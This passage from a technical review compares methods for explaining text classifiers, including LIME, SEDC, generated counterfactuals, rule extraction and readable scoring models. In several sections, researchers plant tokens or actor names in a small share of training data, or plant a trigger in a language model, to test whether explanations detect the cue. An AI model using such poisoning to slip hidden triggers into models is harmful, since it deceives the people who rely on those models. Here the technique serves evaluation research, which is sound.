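A negative sufficiency means that the classifier was more confident when given only the named words than when given the whole passage. Parallel local search had the best sufficiency in all ten comparisons (five datasets, with and without the extra training) and the best comprehensiveness in nine. Even random search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of the ten.

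This doesn't mean that LIME is worse than guessing, because both searches choose words using the same measure on which they are later scored, and LIME doesn't use it. Hase and colleagues accept this when the classifier has been trained on damaged texts, since the measure then reflects something the classifier learned. With an ordinary classifier, a search can exploit erratic outputs on damaged text, which probably explains part of the drop from 72.8 to 47.8.

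### Tests with a planted cue

Better scores on a removal measure are useful only if the measure is accurate. One alternative is to ask people to mark the words that justify a label, but a classifier may rely on other words. Sarpong and Commey note that methods with good removal scores often miss the words people mark, which could reflect a flaw in the methods or in the comparison. If researchers plant a cue in the training data, they know that a correct explanation should identify that cue.

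Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, invented tokens that occur in no real text and inserted them into extra training examples, enlarging the datasets by 20%. In the simplest version, one token marks a text as positive and another marks it as negative. In a harder version, these tokens count only if a third is also present. In another, the order of two tokens decides the label. To check that the classifier had learned the rule, the researchers tested it on new texts with planted tokens. It labelled at least 99.7% of them correctly, while a classifier trained on the original data was right half the time, no better than guessing.

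An explanation of such a text should rank the planted tokens highest. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked in the top one or two places, for BERT on film reviews in 2021. The rule with the third token and the rule about order each involve two important tokens.

| Method | One token | Token that needs another | Order of two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
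| Gradient, averaged | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients from mask tokens | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Details that published explanations rarely mention greatly affected the results. The top two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn the several hundred numbers for each token into one score. The best method for BERT found only about half of the planted tokens on an LSTM under the two harder rules.

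The success of the gradient's size seems to conflict with Zafar and colleagues' earlier finding that this measure barely distinguished trained classifiers from partly untrained ones. Both results are probably right. The size of the gradient measures sensitivity, and a classifier becomes extremely sensitive to a token that always decides the label, but real reviews rarely contain such a token.

LIME's results depended on which token replaced the removed words. On short film-review sentences with the rule about a third token, it found 88% of the important tokens when it used the token for unknown words, but only 62% when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is because BERT's training on the task included the unknown-word token but not the mask token, which fits Hase and colleagues' argument about unfamiliar inputs. Deleting words worked worse on average than either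 replacement.

More recent experiments use cues that could occur naturally. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) put one actor's name into a few positive film reviews and another's into a few negative ones. The altered reviews made up about 0.3% of the training set, which was enough to mislead GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its accuracy on positive reviews was 84% with the original names and 54% with the name of the actor added to the negative training reviews.

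The test was whether an explanation scored the planted name higher than a random name in the same review. LIME and a new method based on the model's attention both did this better than integrated gradients. The new method separated the scores more widely than LIME and needed one run of the model instead of 3,000. There is also good evidence that it found the right mechanism, because when Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the parts of the network it identified, the average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6. However, they tested only actors' names, and they warn that the method may wrongly identify a full stop as the reason for a prediction when the model has collected information from the whole sentence there.

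Removed cues are harder to find than added ones. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared pairs of texts that differed by a known piece of sentiment. They scored features inside a language model, not words. The attribution methods identified features affected by an insertion with an accuracy of 0.79, but their accuracy for deletions was 0.52, where guessing gets 0.5. So LIME is probably not the only method that has trouble with absent words.

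### Why one measure cannot settle the matter

A planted cue tests an explanation method on a classifier built for that test. For an ordinary classifier, researchers still have to choose between measures like comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues proved that these two and a third measure, infidelity, can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

Their example uses only four features, which could be words A, B, C and D. With all four present, the classifier's score for its label is 20. Removing A alone lowers it by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. When only two words remain, the score is 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D. Infidelity is the average squared difference between a word's attribution score and the drop in the classifier's score when that word is removed. The other two measures use each explanation's two top-scoring words.

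| Scores for A, B, C, D | Named words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | **0** | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 20 − 7 = **13** | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = **19** |

Each explanation is the best on one measure. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly match the effect of removing each word individually, yet A and B alone give the prediction almost no support. C and D look unimportant when removed one at a time, but removing both leaves only A and B, so the prediction loses almost all its support. Adding a word never lowers the classifier's score in this example, so the reversals do not depend on negation or similar effects. The proof does not show how often such reversals happen in practice.

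Shanklin and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to look for one correct measure. A list of two words could mean that the label depends on those words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words are enough to support it, which sufficiency tests. They propose choosing the measure according to how the explanation will be used. On this view, a doctor who reads only the highlighted lines of a discharge note needs them to be sufficient, while a rejected applicant who wants to challenge the decision needs to know what it depended on.

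They try out the idea on American credit notices, using a method that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the principal reasons. It calculates Shapley values for the difference between the applicant and a reference profile that the bank would approve. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone who only just qualifies, because the notice is supposed to show the applicant where she fell short. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but its published example used a considerably stronger profile.

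The purpose of the notice gives less guidance when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the figure for credit use would lower the risk by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If that figure was a mistake, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

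Scoring each factor by the effect of changing it alone does not always work. If two faults are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so both score zero. Knowing how an explanation will be used thus narrows the choice of measure but does not always settle it. This leaves a lender some room to pick the measure that suits it, and Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to publish which measure they chose and why.

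### Generating realistic neighbours

If broken sentences cause the problem, a method could fit its surrogate to complete sentences instead. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) developed two such methods, XPROA and XPROB, in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*.

XPROA uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a text into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the text from them. It starts with the 20 real reviews most similar to the one being explained, among those the classifier gives the opposite label. It moves in small steps between pairs of these reviews, then towards the original review, and turns each point along the way back into text. XPROB, which doesn't use an autoencoder, takes 80 similar reviews with the opposite label and puts the original's words into them one by one, choosing positions where the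 neighbouring words make each word likely. Both methods then fit a weighted linear model to the classifier's outputs, as LIME does.

Since the new texts contain new words, these methods can score words that the original lacks, which LIME cannot do. For "i love this story", XPROA scored "hate" as a word that would count against a positive label. For "the desserts were very bland", it listed "sausage" as a negative word. This odd result matches the behavior of the classifier, which labeled a sentence praising the sausage as negative. In the training data, "sausage" was more than four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones.

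In 2023 Cai and colleagues compared the methods on restaurant reviews from Yelp and the titles of Amazon reviews, which averaged eight or nine words. The classifiers were a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and a neural network.

| Data and classifier | Fidelity: LIME | Fidelity: XPROA | Fidelity: XPROB | Seconds: LIME | Seconds: XPROA | Seconds: XPROB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
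| Amazon, random forest | 0.963 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.11 | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Amazon, neural network | 0.896 | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.02 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Yelp, random forest | 0.924 | 0.959 | 0.915 | 0.10 | 14.9 | 0.9 |
| Yelp, neural network | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.02 | 4.3 | 0.8 |

XPROA had higher fidelity than LIME in three of the four cases, once by a negligible margin, but took roughly 150 to 250 times as long. XPROB had higher fidelity than LIME in only one case. Fidelity is a poor guide to the quality of these explanations. An older method, XSPELLS, scored 1.000 in every case because its surrogate is a decision tree, which can fit any set of samples if it grows deep enough. Yet edits based on its explanations lowered the classifier's confidence less than edits based on any other method's.

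On that last test, XPROA and XPROB did much better than LIME. For the neural network on Yelp, edits based on XPROA's explanations lowered confidence by 83 points on average, compared with 51 for LIME. But Cai and colleagues acknowledge that XPROA and XPROB had an advantage, because their edits could insert words like "hate", while LIME's could only delete or repeat words already there.

The generator also adds a source of error. Cai and colleagues found that XPROA's explanations depend heavily on which autoencoder it uses. When they put the same adjective into five similar sentences, its score varied most under XPROA, less under LIME and least under XPROB. XPROB's weakness is that it produces ungrammatical neighbours, such as "love very poor story". These results don't show how well either method would work on a full-length letter.

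### Counterfactuals written by language models

Language models can now write a changed version of a text directly. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) prompts a model to edit a film review as little as possible so that its label reverses, then prompts the model to label the edited review to check whether the label changed.

*iFlip* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model feedback on its attempts to reverse a label by editing the text, then lets it try again. People rated its edits an average of 68% higher than those of two earlier methods, which often changed only part of a name or produced unnatural text. Feedback based on attribution scores was less effective at reversing labels than the other kinds. Changing the highest-scoring words was apparently not enough when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from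 another. An accurate list of important words may therefore leave a reader unsure what would change the decision.

A fluent edit can also change more than intended. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) acknowledges this risk and recommends that people check the rewrites. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found clear signs of the problem when they used GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of texts. The model nearly always corrected typos too, whatever it had been told to change. It could also change too little, as in one review where it changed the worst movie to the best but left the reviewer's rating at 2.

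Reber and colleagues developed their correction for reward models, which score chatbots' answers, but it would work for text classifiers too. They have the language model rewrite its own rewrite back to the original sentiment, then compare the two rewrites. Suppose a classifier gives a negative review with typing errors 20 points. The positive rewrite, which has no typing errors, gets 55, which suggests that sentiment adds 35 points. Rewriting it back to negative produces a review without typing errors that gets 25. The effect of sentiment is therefore 30 points, and the other 5 came from correcting the typing errors.

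They proved that this gives the right average over many texts if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effects simply add to the effect of sentiment. An auditor could use the method to test whether a classifier penalises a certain tone. It is less useful to one applicant, because unwanted changes that cancel out on average may not cancel out in her letter.

Measures of edit size do not catch every unwanted change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures how often an edit reverses the label and how much of the original it preserves. Deleting "not" from "The staff were not helpful" preserves 80% of the words, and so does replacing it with "very", although "very" adds an emphasis that the writer never intended. The study also measures the share of edits that fall on words people have marked as evidence. This measure favors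 edits that seem plausible to people, and it would penalize an edit that correctly showed what the classifier relied on if that was an irrelevant feature such as a message header.

A lender can check a single letter more directly. Suppose a language model changes the hospital stay to a trip abroad, replaces "promise" with "intend" and corrects the spelling, and the loan classifier then approves the application. The lender can undo these changes separately and in combination, and run the classifier on each version. Three changes make only eight versions, all readable, and by comparing the results the lender can see which change or combination reversed the refusal.

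## Experiments with methods designed for sparse text

A linear classifier on a bag of words has tens of thousands of coefficients. Anyone with access to it can print them, but there are too many to read easily, so an explanation method is still useful.

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, used data from a company that helped advertisers keep their ads off adult web pages. The 25,706 pages, half of them adult, contained 73,730 different words. A linear classifier labelled 96.2% of the test pages correctly. People usually summarise such a classifier by listing the words with the largest coefficients, and here the top three were "welcome", "enter" and "adult". These words make sense because many adult sites open with a page that greets visitors and asks them to confirm their age. But the first 700 words on the list did not include "porn", and the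 first 10,000 did not include "xxx".

Martens and Provost also measured how many decisions the list could explain, using 100 test pages that the classifier had labelled adult. They counted a page as explained if removing some of the listed words would change its label. The list had to include more than 2,000 words to explain half of the pages.

### Large coefficients on rare words

A word's coefficient measures its effect when it occurs but doesn't reflect how often it occurs. Suppose a classifier for atheism posts adds 4 points for "livesey", which occurs in 10 of 10,000 posts (0.1% coverage), and 1 point for "god", which occurs in 2,000 (20% coverage). "Livesey" ranks above "god" by coefficient, but over the whole collection it contributes 40 points and "god" contributes 2,000.

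Data about online behaviour is sparse in the same way. A 2013 study predicted people's intelligence from the Facebook pages they had liked, and the best predictors of high intelligence included "Thunderstorms" and "Curly Fries". The average user had liked only 170 of the 55,814 pages. Ramon and colleagues point out that those predictors therefore don't explain most of the model's predictions of high intelligence.

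One remedy is to explain many individual decisions and add up the results, so that a feature scores highly only if it matters often. Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, tried this on a linear model that identified likely customers of a luxury retailer by which of several million websites they had visited. To compare this ranking with one based on the largest coefficients, they kept only the top features from each, set all the others to zero, and counted how many customers the model still identified. For lists of almost every length, the top features from the summed explanations accounted for about twice as many customers as those with the largest coefficients. eBay ranked 17th by coefficient, but its share of the total importance was about 40 times larger in the summed explanations than in the coefficients.

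Coverage alone is not very useful either. When Moeyersoms and colleagues ranked the websites by coverage, answers.com came first and CNN seventh, which is of little help to a luxury retailer.

The nearest equivalent for text is the 2014 study of adult pages, in which Martens and Provost ranked words by how often they occurred in explanations of individual pages. This ranking explained more pages than any other they tried, but the comparison was biased in its favor because the explanations apparently came from the same 100 pages used to test it. Those explanations contained 810 different words, so a list of all 810 was bound to cover every page that had an explanation.

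A developer could also avoid the problem by training the classifier on a few hundred words. Ramon and colleagues cite several studies in which selecting or merging features made classifiers less accurate, because many words each contribute a little. They still recommend testing a simpler model first. On data from a Czech dating site, a small decision tree was more accurate than the full model they had set out to explain.

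### Searching for words whose removal changes the label

Martens and Provost's method, SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), explains one document at a time. It returns a set of words from the document such that removing all of them changes the label, but removing only some of them does not. This is a counterfactual explanation in which words can only be deleted.

Suppose an advertising filter classifies a page that says "Welcome to our wine shop. You must be an adult to enter." The filter drops the very common words, which leaves five. It labels any page that scores above zero as adult, and this page scores 1.0.

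| Words removed | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Adult |
| adult | 0.4 | Adult |
| enter | 0.5 | Adult |
| welcome | 0.7 | Adult |
| shop | 1.1 | Adult |
| wine | 1.2 | Adult |
| adult, welcome | 0.1 | Adult |
| adult, shop | 0.5 | Adult |
| adult, wine | 0.6 | Adult |
| adult, enter | −0.1 | Not adult |

SEDC first removes each word on its own. None of these removals changes the label, so it takes the word whose removal lowered the score most, "adult", and tries removing it together with each of the other four words. Removing "adult" and "enter" together changes the label, so that pair is the explanation. The search took nine runs of the classifier, whereas trying every combination of the five words would have taken 31. SEDC can then look for further explanations, skipping any larger set that contains both "adult" and "enter", since it would include unnecessary words.

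For a linear classifier, the first explanation SEDC finds is always one of the shortest possible. Removing words lowers the score by the sum of their contributions, and SEDC removes the largest contributions first. If removing the three words with the largest contributions does not change the label, removing any other three won't either. Martens and Provost proved this for both TF-IDF weights and simple presence or absence, assuming that removing one word leaves the other words' weights unchanged. SEDC ensures this by setting the removed word's column to zero. Deleting the words from the document and resubmitting it could produce a slightly different score if the system rescales each document. For a nonlinear classifier, a shorter explanation than the first one SEDC finds may exist.

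Sparsity makes the search manageable. The vocabulary has 73,730 words, but SEDC only has to consider those in the document, typically a few dozen to a few hundred. For a post with 68 distinct words, finding a four-word explanation takes 266 classifier runs if the search never backtracks, while testing every set of four would take more than 800,000. Removing words also disrupts a bag-of-words model less than a transformer. A bag of words has no grammar to break, and nearly all of its columns are already zero, so a row with a few more zeros still resembles the others.

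### What the explanations of adult pages looked like

In 2014 Martens and Provost allowed up to 30 words per explanation. SEDC found an explanation within that limit for 84% of the pages that the linear classifier labelled adult, and the shortest explanation for a page averaged 15 words. For a nonlinear classifier the figures were 82% and 11 words. Finding the first explanation took about three seconds for the linear classifier and nearly three minutes for the nonlinear one, mainly because the nonlinear classifier was much slower to run.

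Pages that the classifier had wrongly labelled adult were easier to explain than those it had correctly labelled adult. SEDC explained 90% of the wrongly labelled pages, using nine words on average, compared with 76% and 15 words for the correctly labelled ones. This is useful because people mostly ask for explanations of decisions that look wrong. Removing the words "searches" and "airline" from one wrongly labelled page changed its classification from adult to non-adult.

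For another page, the explanation included "investments", "index" and "fund", which made no obvious sense. Martens and Provost looked up the most similar page in the training data. It shared 44 of the page's 57 words and was labeled adult, so the classifier had probably learned from a doubtful label, which a list of words from the page could not have revealed.

A page full of adult words is harder to explain, because removing a few of them leaves plenty of others. One explanation contained 35 words, including "you", "if" and "are". It met the definition, but a reader would learn more from the first three or four words than from the whole set. A page also usually has many explanations. SEDC found 25 per page on average for the linear classifier, of which 12 were equally short, and the definition does not specify which to show.

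### SEDC compared with LIME-C and SHAP-C

LIME and SHAP score every word but do not determine how many words a reader needs to see. In *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) turned both into searches for counterfactuals. LIME-C scores the words with LIME and removes them in descending order of score until the label changes. SHAP-C does the same with SHAP's scores. Each method used 5,000 altered copies of the document.

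Only three of the 13 datasets in the comparison contained text: tweets about airlines, tweets sorted by topic, and 20 Newsgroups posts, where the task was to recognise the atheism group. The other ten recorded behaviour such as liking pages or watching films. The text classifiers were support vector machines, a type common before transformers, and included both linear and nonlinear versions. An explanation could have at most 30 features, and SEDC could extend at most 50 sets of words while searching for one.

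These are the 2020 results on text for the nonlinear classifier. Explanation sizes and times are medians, and all three methods had the same median size.

| Data | Distinct words per text | Words removed | Words removed by random search | Seconds: SEDC | Seconds: LIME-C | Seconds: SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tweets | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.18 | 0.10 |
| Topic tweets | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
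| 20 Newsgroups | 63 | 1 | 8 | 0.10 | 1.94 | 2.39 |

All three methods found an explanation for every tweet. SEDC and SHAP-C also found one for every newsgroup post, while LIME-C failed on about 1% of the posts. The results for the linear classifier were similar, except that explanations of topic tweets and newsgroup posts had a median length of two words.

The text experiments therefore give little reason to prefer one method over another for the quality of its explanations. SEDC was much faster, and it always returns the same explanation for the same document, while LIME-C and SHAP-C depend on random samples, so their explanations can change from one run to the next. The tweets were an easy test, since even random search, which removes any word that lowers the score, needed only one or two more words than the other methods. The newsgroup posts are better evidence that SEDC, LIME-C and SHAP-C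 can all pick out the words that matter.

Oddly, one or two words were enough for these posts, while adult pages had needed 15. This may be partly because many of the posts labelled atheist only just passed the threshold, which Ramon and colleagues set so that the classifier gave that label to about 5% of the test posts. The adult pages had much more evidence than they needed. If that is the reason, a one-word explanation is also a sign that the decision was close.

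### Where the search fails

SEDC's failures in 2020 were on behavioural data. For a neural network that predicted people's gender from their Facebook likes, SEDC explained 70% of the decisions, compared with 94% for LIME-C and 90% for SHAP-C. For some people, removing any single like left the network's score unchanged, so SEDC picked a like at random and often used up its 50 attempts before finding a useful combination. LIME and SHAP avoid this because most of the altered copies they generate are missing many features at once.

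The same thing can happen with text. *Double Trouble* (2021) includes the sentence "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age", which a classifier labelled positive with a confidence of 1.0. Removing any one of its seven words left the confidence at 1.0. One can try all 127 combinations of seven words, but a long review has too many to try. SEDC's perfect record on text therefore comes from classifiers whose scores respond to single words, and SEDC might do worse on a transformer that assigns its prediction a confidence near 1.0.

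LIME-C and SHAP-C may have trouble there too. Ramon and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a feature with a high SHAP score need not be in any counterfactual explanation, and that one with a low score may be. Attribution-based feedback also gave weaker results in the 2026 iFlip experiments, which is consistent with this concern.

Like LIME, SEDC cannot cite words that are missing. If deleting "hospital" and every other unfavourable word from the loan letter still leaves its writer below the threshold, SEDC returns nothing. Martens and Provost deliberately set this problem aside. They designed SEDC to explain why a page received a label such as "adult", and argued that a page often doesn't receive the label just because it contains none of the countless combinations of words that would have produced it.

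SEDC found an explanation for each of 46 adult pages that the classifier had missed. Removing words such as "blog" and "policy" changed the label to adult. This worked because the pages also contained adult words, which the harmless words had outweighed.

### Rules for the whole classifier

An auditor who wants to know how a classifier treats documents in general would need thousands of these explanations, and they have little in common. In the study of adult pages, one page's explanations contained only Spanish words. The obvious alternative is rule extraction, which trains a small decision tree on the labels the classifier assigns.

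In 2014, Martens and Provost trained a decision tree to imitate a classifier that detects adult web pages. The tree had 327 nodes but agreed with the classifier on only 87% of pages, and pruning it to a readable size lowered the agreement further. Half the pages were adult, so a tree that always gave the same answer would have agreed on about 50%.

In their 2021 work on metafeatures, Ramon and colleagues name three obstacles to extracting rules from text: imitating the classifier closely can take hundreds of rules, some rule-learning programs cannot handle as many columns as text data has, and single words lose their context.

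Low coverage causes the first of these. A decision tree that asks at most five questions about any document contains at most 31 questions in total, so it can use at most 31 words. In 20 Newsgroups, a word appears in about 25 posts on average, so 31 words of average frequency would cover at most about 775 of the 18,846 posts, or 4%. The tree would treat all the other posts alike. In practice, it uses more common words, but they are not always the informative ones.

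Longer phrases would restore some context but apply to even fewer texts. *DISCO* (2024) describes a method that extracts rules about sequences of words from BERT classifiers. On film reviews, it found that "don't even" led to a negative label, a shortcut that a list of single words would not show. The rules mostly agreed with LIME's explanations of individual reviews, which is some evidence, but not proof, that they are faithful. On a collection of short sentences, most sequences were so rare that a few rules dominated.

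### Grouping words into metafeatures

Ramon and colleagues instead merged words into larger groups. Their main method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates a large table of posts and words as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. With 18,846 posts, 41,356 words and, say, 70 groups, the first smaller table has a row for each post, which shows how strongly that post uses each of the 70 groups. The second has a column for each word, which shows how strongly that word belongs to each group. Words that tend to occur in the same posts get similar columns in the second table. Because no number is negative, groups cannot cancel each other out, which makes them easier to interpret.

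Next, the method assigns each word to the one group where its number is highest. For every post, it adds up the weights of the words in each group and divides by the number of distinct words in the post. Suppose one group contains "car", "auto" and "engine" and another contains "god" and "belief". A post consisting of "auto", "engine" and "belief", each with a weight of 1, gets 2/3 for the first group and 1/3 for the second. The method then trains a decision tree to predict the classifier's labels from these values, called metafeatures. A rule in the tree might be "if the religion group is above 0.3, the post is about atheism". The method tries between 10 and 1,000 groups and keeps the number of groups that gives the highest fidelity on examples set aside for this choice.

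Grouping words can increase coverage considerably. If each of 20 words occurs in 25 posts and no two words share a post, the group covers 500 posts, while a single word covers 25. However, each word belongs to only one group. "Drive" has to go with either the disks or the cars, and it counts towards that group even in posts where it has the other meaning.

In 2021, Ramon and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, with logistic regression as the classifier and trees of at most five levels. The table gives the fidelity of the extracted rules in percent.

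| Data | Type | Rules from single features | Rules from metafeatures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr comments | Behaviour | 63.23 | 83.69 | +20.46 |
| Dating-site ratings | Behaviour | 77.18 | 94.52 | +17.34 |
| Facebook likes | Behaviour | 75.08 | 81.73 | +6.65 |
| MovieLens, large | Behaviour | 75.53 | 78.92 | +3.39 |
| Yahoo films | Behaviour | 77.32 | 80.41 | +3.09 |
| MovieLens, small | Behaviour | 72.43 | 75.29 | +2.86 |
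| Supermarket purchases | Behaviour | 68.72 | 69.39 | +0.67 |
| Airline tweets | Text | 90.53 | 90.79 | +0.26 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Text | 96.38 | 96.11 | −0.27 |

The average gain was 6.05 points, all of it from behavioural data. The seven behavioural datasets gained 7.8 points on average, while one text dataset gained almost exactly as much as the other lost. Flickr and the dating site supplied more than two thirds of the total gain. On Flickr, the rules from single features were barely better than always answering "no", which would have scored about 63%.

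Always answering "no" does even better on 20 Newsgroups. It would agree with the classifier on nearly 96% of posts, because only about 4% belong to the atheism group and the researchers set the classifier's threshold to match. Both sets of rules beat that by less than a percentage point. Ramon and colleagues therefore also report an F-score, which ignores posts that both the rules and the classifier label as not about atheism. It fell from 32.68 to 27.67 with metafeatures. The F-scores and fidelity together can be used to estimate how many of the classifier's positive posts the rules also labelled positive.

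| Data | Fidelity of always answering "no" | Positives caught by single-word rules | Positives caught by metafeature rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tweets | 84% | 52% | 54% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 96% | 21% | 18% |

So neither set of rules describes the newsgroup classifier well. Both miss around four fifths of the posts it labelled atheist, which are the posts an auditor would ask about.

Metafeatures also made the rules for text less stable. Ramon and colleagues extracted rules from ten resampled versions of each dataset and measured how much the features in them overlapped. On airline tweets the overlap fell from 33% to 18%, and on 20 Newsgroups from 26% to 16%. Part of the drop occurs because the method regroups the features for each version of the data and gets different groups each time. On some of the behavioural data, which needed only ten groups compared with 700 for the airline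 tweets, the same few groups kept reappearing and the overlap rose above 65%.

Across the nine datasets, the gain from metafeatures was largest where the best metafeature separated the classifier's labels much better than the best single feature did (the correlation was 0.81). Text may have benefited so little because a single word, such as "thanks" in airline tweets, can already separate most of the labels. A Flickr picture has only two or three active features out of 190,991, so any one feature there does very little to separate the labels.

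Readability is also uncertain. With 70 groups for 41,356 words, an average newsgroup metafeature contains almost 600 words. Readers would see only the top few words and have to guess what the rest have in common. Ramon and colleagues assume that the groups are meaningful and leave user testing to others. Groups made by hand are easier to name, but the team tested them on only two behavioural datasets, and on one of these, fidelity was lower than with single features.

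### Later tests on text

The 2021 experiment used a linear bag-of-words classifier, which ignores context just as the rules do. Language models use context, so rules based on individual words should imitate them even less well, and recent results suggest this. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from small language models fine-tuned for tasks such as detecting spam, toxic comments and sarcasm. In five of these tasks, a rule using the single most informative word agreed with the classifier 61.4% of the time. With 32 words, agreement was still only 74.6%. The classes were nearly balanced, so always giving the same answer would have scored between 50% and 57%.

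Their own method, J-Miner, takes its features from inside the classifier. As the model processes a text, J-Miner translates the numbers in the model's middle layers into words from its vocabulary and records the highest-scoring ones. For one negative text, these included "worse" and "amazing", neither of which occurred in the text. J-Miner discards the label names, keeps the words that come up much more often for one label than for the other, and fits a weighted sum of these features to the classifier's decisions. In the same five tasks, one feature gave a fidelity of 80.4%, and 16 gave 91.6%.

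A rule can agree with an accurate classifier simply by being accurate too, so Gao and colleagues separately examined 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong. J-Miner's rules made the same mistake on 66% of them, compared with 51% for the single-word rules, but this was still far below 91.6%. The researchers also refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's. Average fidelity over six tasks fell only from 88.8% to 88.7%, which suggests that the weights describe the task about as much as the particular classifier.

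These features avoid the coverage problem, because "worse" can be active in a text that expresses the idea in other words. But Gao and colleagues warn that the names label events inside the model and do not have their ordinary meanings. An applicant told that "worse" had counted against her, when she had never written it, would not know what to dispute. Deleting words that the rules pointed to shifted the classifier's score in the predicted direction more often than deleting random words did, which is some evidence of a link to the actual text.

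Explanations can also avoid relying on single words by using concepts that a language model names. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) compares rules built from such concepts with rules from an older method, GELPE, which uses only the presence or absence of words. Both sets of rules imitated a language model that judges whether content is harmful. Across five datasets, the concept rules had an average fidelity of 85% and the word rules 59%. The gap was widest on HarmBench, at 98% against 34%. But HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so a rule that always answered "harmful" might have done as well as the concept rules. On BeaverTails, both sets of rules scored 71%.

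*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) proposes a test that extracted rules cannot pass just by agreeing with the labels by chance. The researchers plant a known trigger in a language model's behaviour and check whether the highest-ranked rules pick out the same inputs as the trigger. They left GELPE out of the comparison because it handles only the presence or absence of words.

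None of these experiments tried groups of words from matrix factorisation, so the case for using them on text still depends on the two datasets from 2021. The newer work does support the diagnosis that single words cover too little, but broader features do not guarantee a short explanation. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) describes attempts to imitate a transformer that marks essays, using measurable features of the writing. Small weighted sums of those features reproduced the marks only moderately well. A random forest reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation, but it is also too complex to interpret directly, so the researchers used SHAP to explain it.

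## Experiments that turn text into a few named features

Extracted rules and metafeatures describe a classifier already trained on the full text. The alternative is to convert each document into a short row of named features, like a row in the bank's table, and train the classifier only on those rows.

### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin defines a black box as a formula that is either too complicated to understand or proprietary. Explanations of a black box can be wrong. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because people can read its calculation.

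Rudin gives the example of Glenn Rodriguez, an American prisoner who was refused parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. With a readable formula, a prisoner's lawyer can correct the wrong entry, recalculate the score and show how much the mistake changed it.

Rudin disputes the usual objection to readable models, calling it a myth that they are necessarily less accurate. In a 2020 talk, Rudin added that people who understand a model can find its faults, and so may end up with a more accurate one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) sets out a rule Rudin proposed, under which nobody could use a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life without first proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. If lawmakers adopted the rule, black boxes would rarely or never qualify.

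This argument is easiest to accept when the data is already a table. With a document, someone has to choose the columns, and the classifier cannot use anything they leave out. In theory, the best possible classifier on the full text is at least as accurate as the best one on features computed from it, since it could compute those features itself. But real classifiers learn from limited data and may be more accurate without irrelevant words, so only experiments can measure how much accuracy is lost in the conversion.

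### Asking every document the same questions

The simplest way to make the columns is to have a language model answer a fixed list of questions about each document. Suppose a lender does this with the loan letter that mentions a hospital stay and missed rent. Every applicant starts with 50 points and needs 60.

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Has the writer missed a payment in the past year? | Yes | −20 |
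| Does the letter give a temporary cause? | Yes | +15 |
| Does the letter state a regular income? | No | 0 (a "yes" earns 25) |

The writer scores 45 points and fails, but she can see that a regular income would have raised her score to 70. Unlike LIME and SEDC, fixed questions can show what a letter lacks, because each question has its own column whether or not the letter answers it.

People can now read the scoring rule, but they still can't read the language model that fills in the answers. The model's mistakes are easier to find than a wrong attribution score, because anyone who reads the letter can answer the same questions and compare. A systematic bias would be harder for an applicant to spot. For example, if the model missed temporary causes more often in clumsily written letters, she could correct her own answer but would not see the pattern. An auditor could find it by having people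 answer the questions for a sample of letters.

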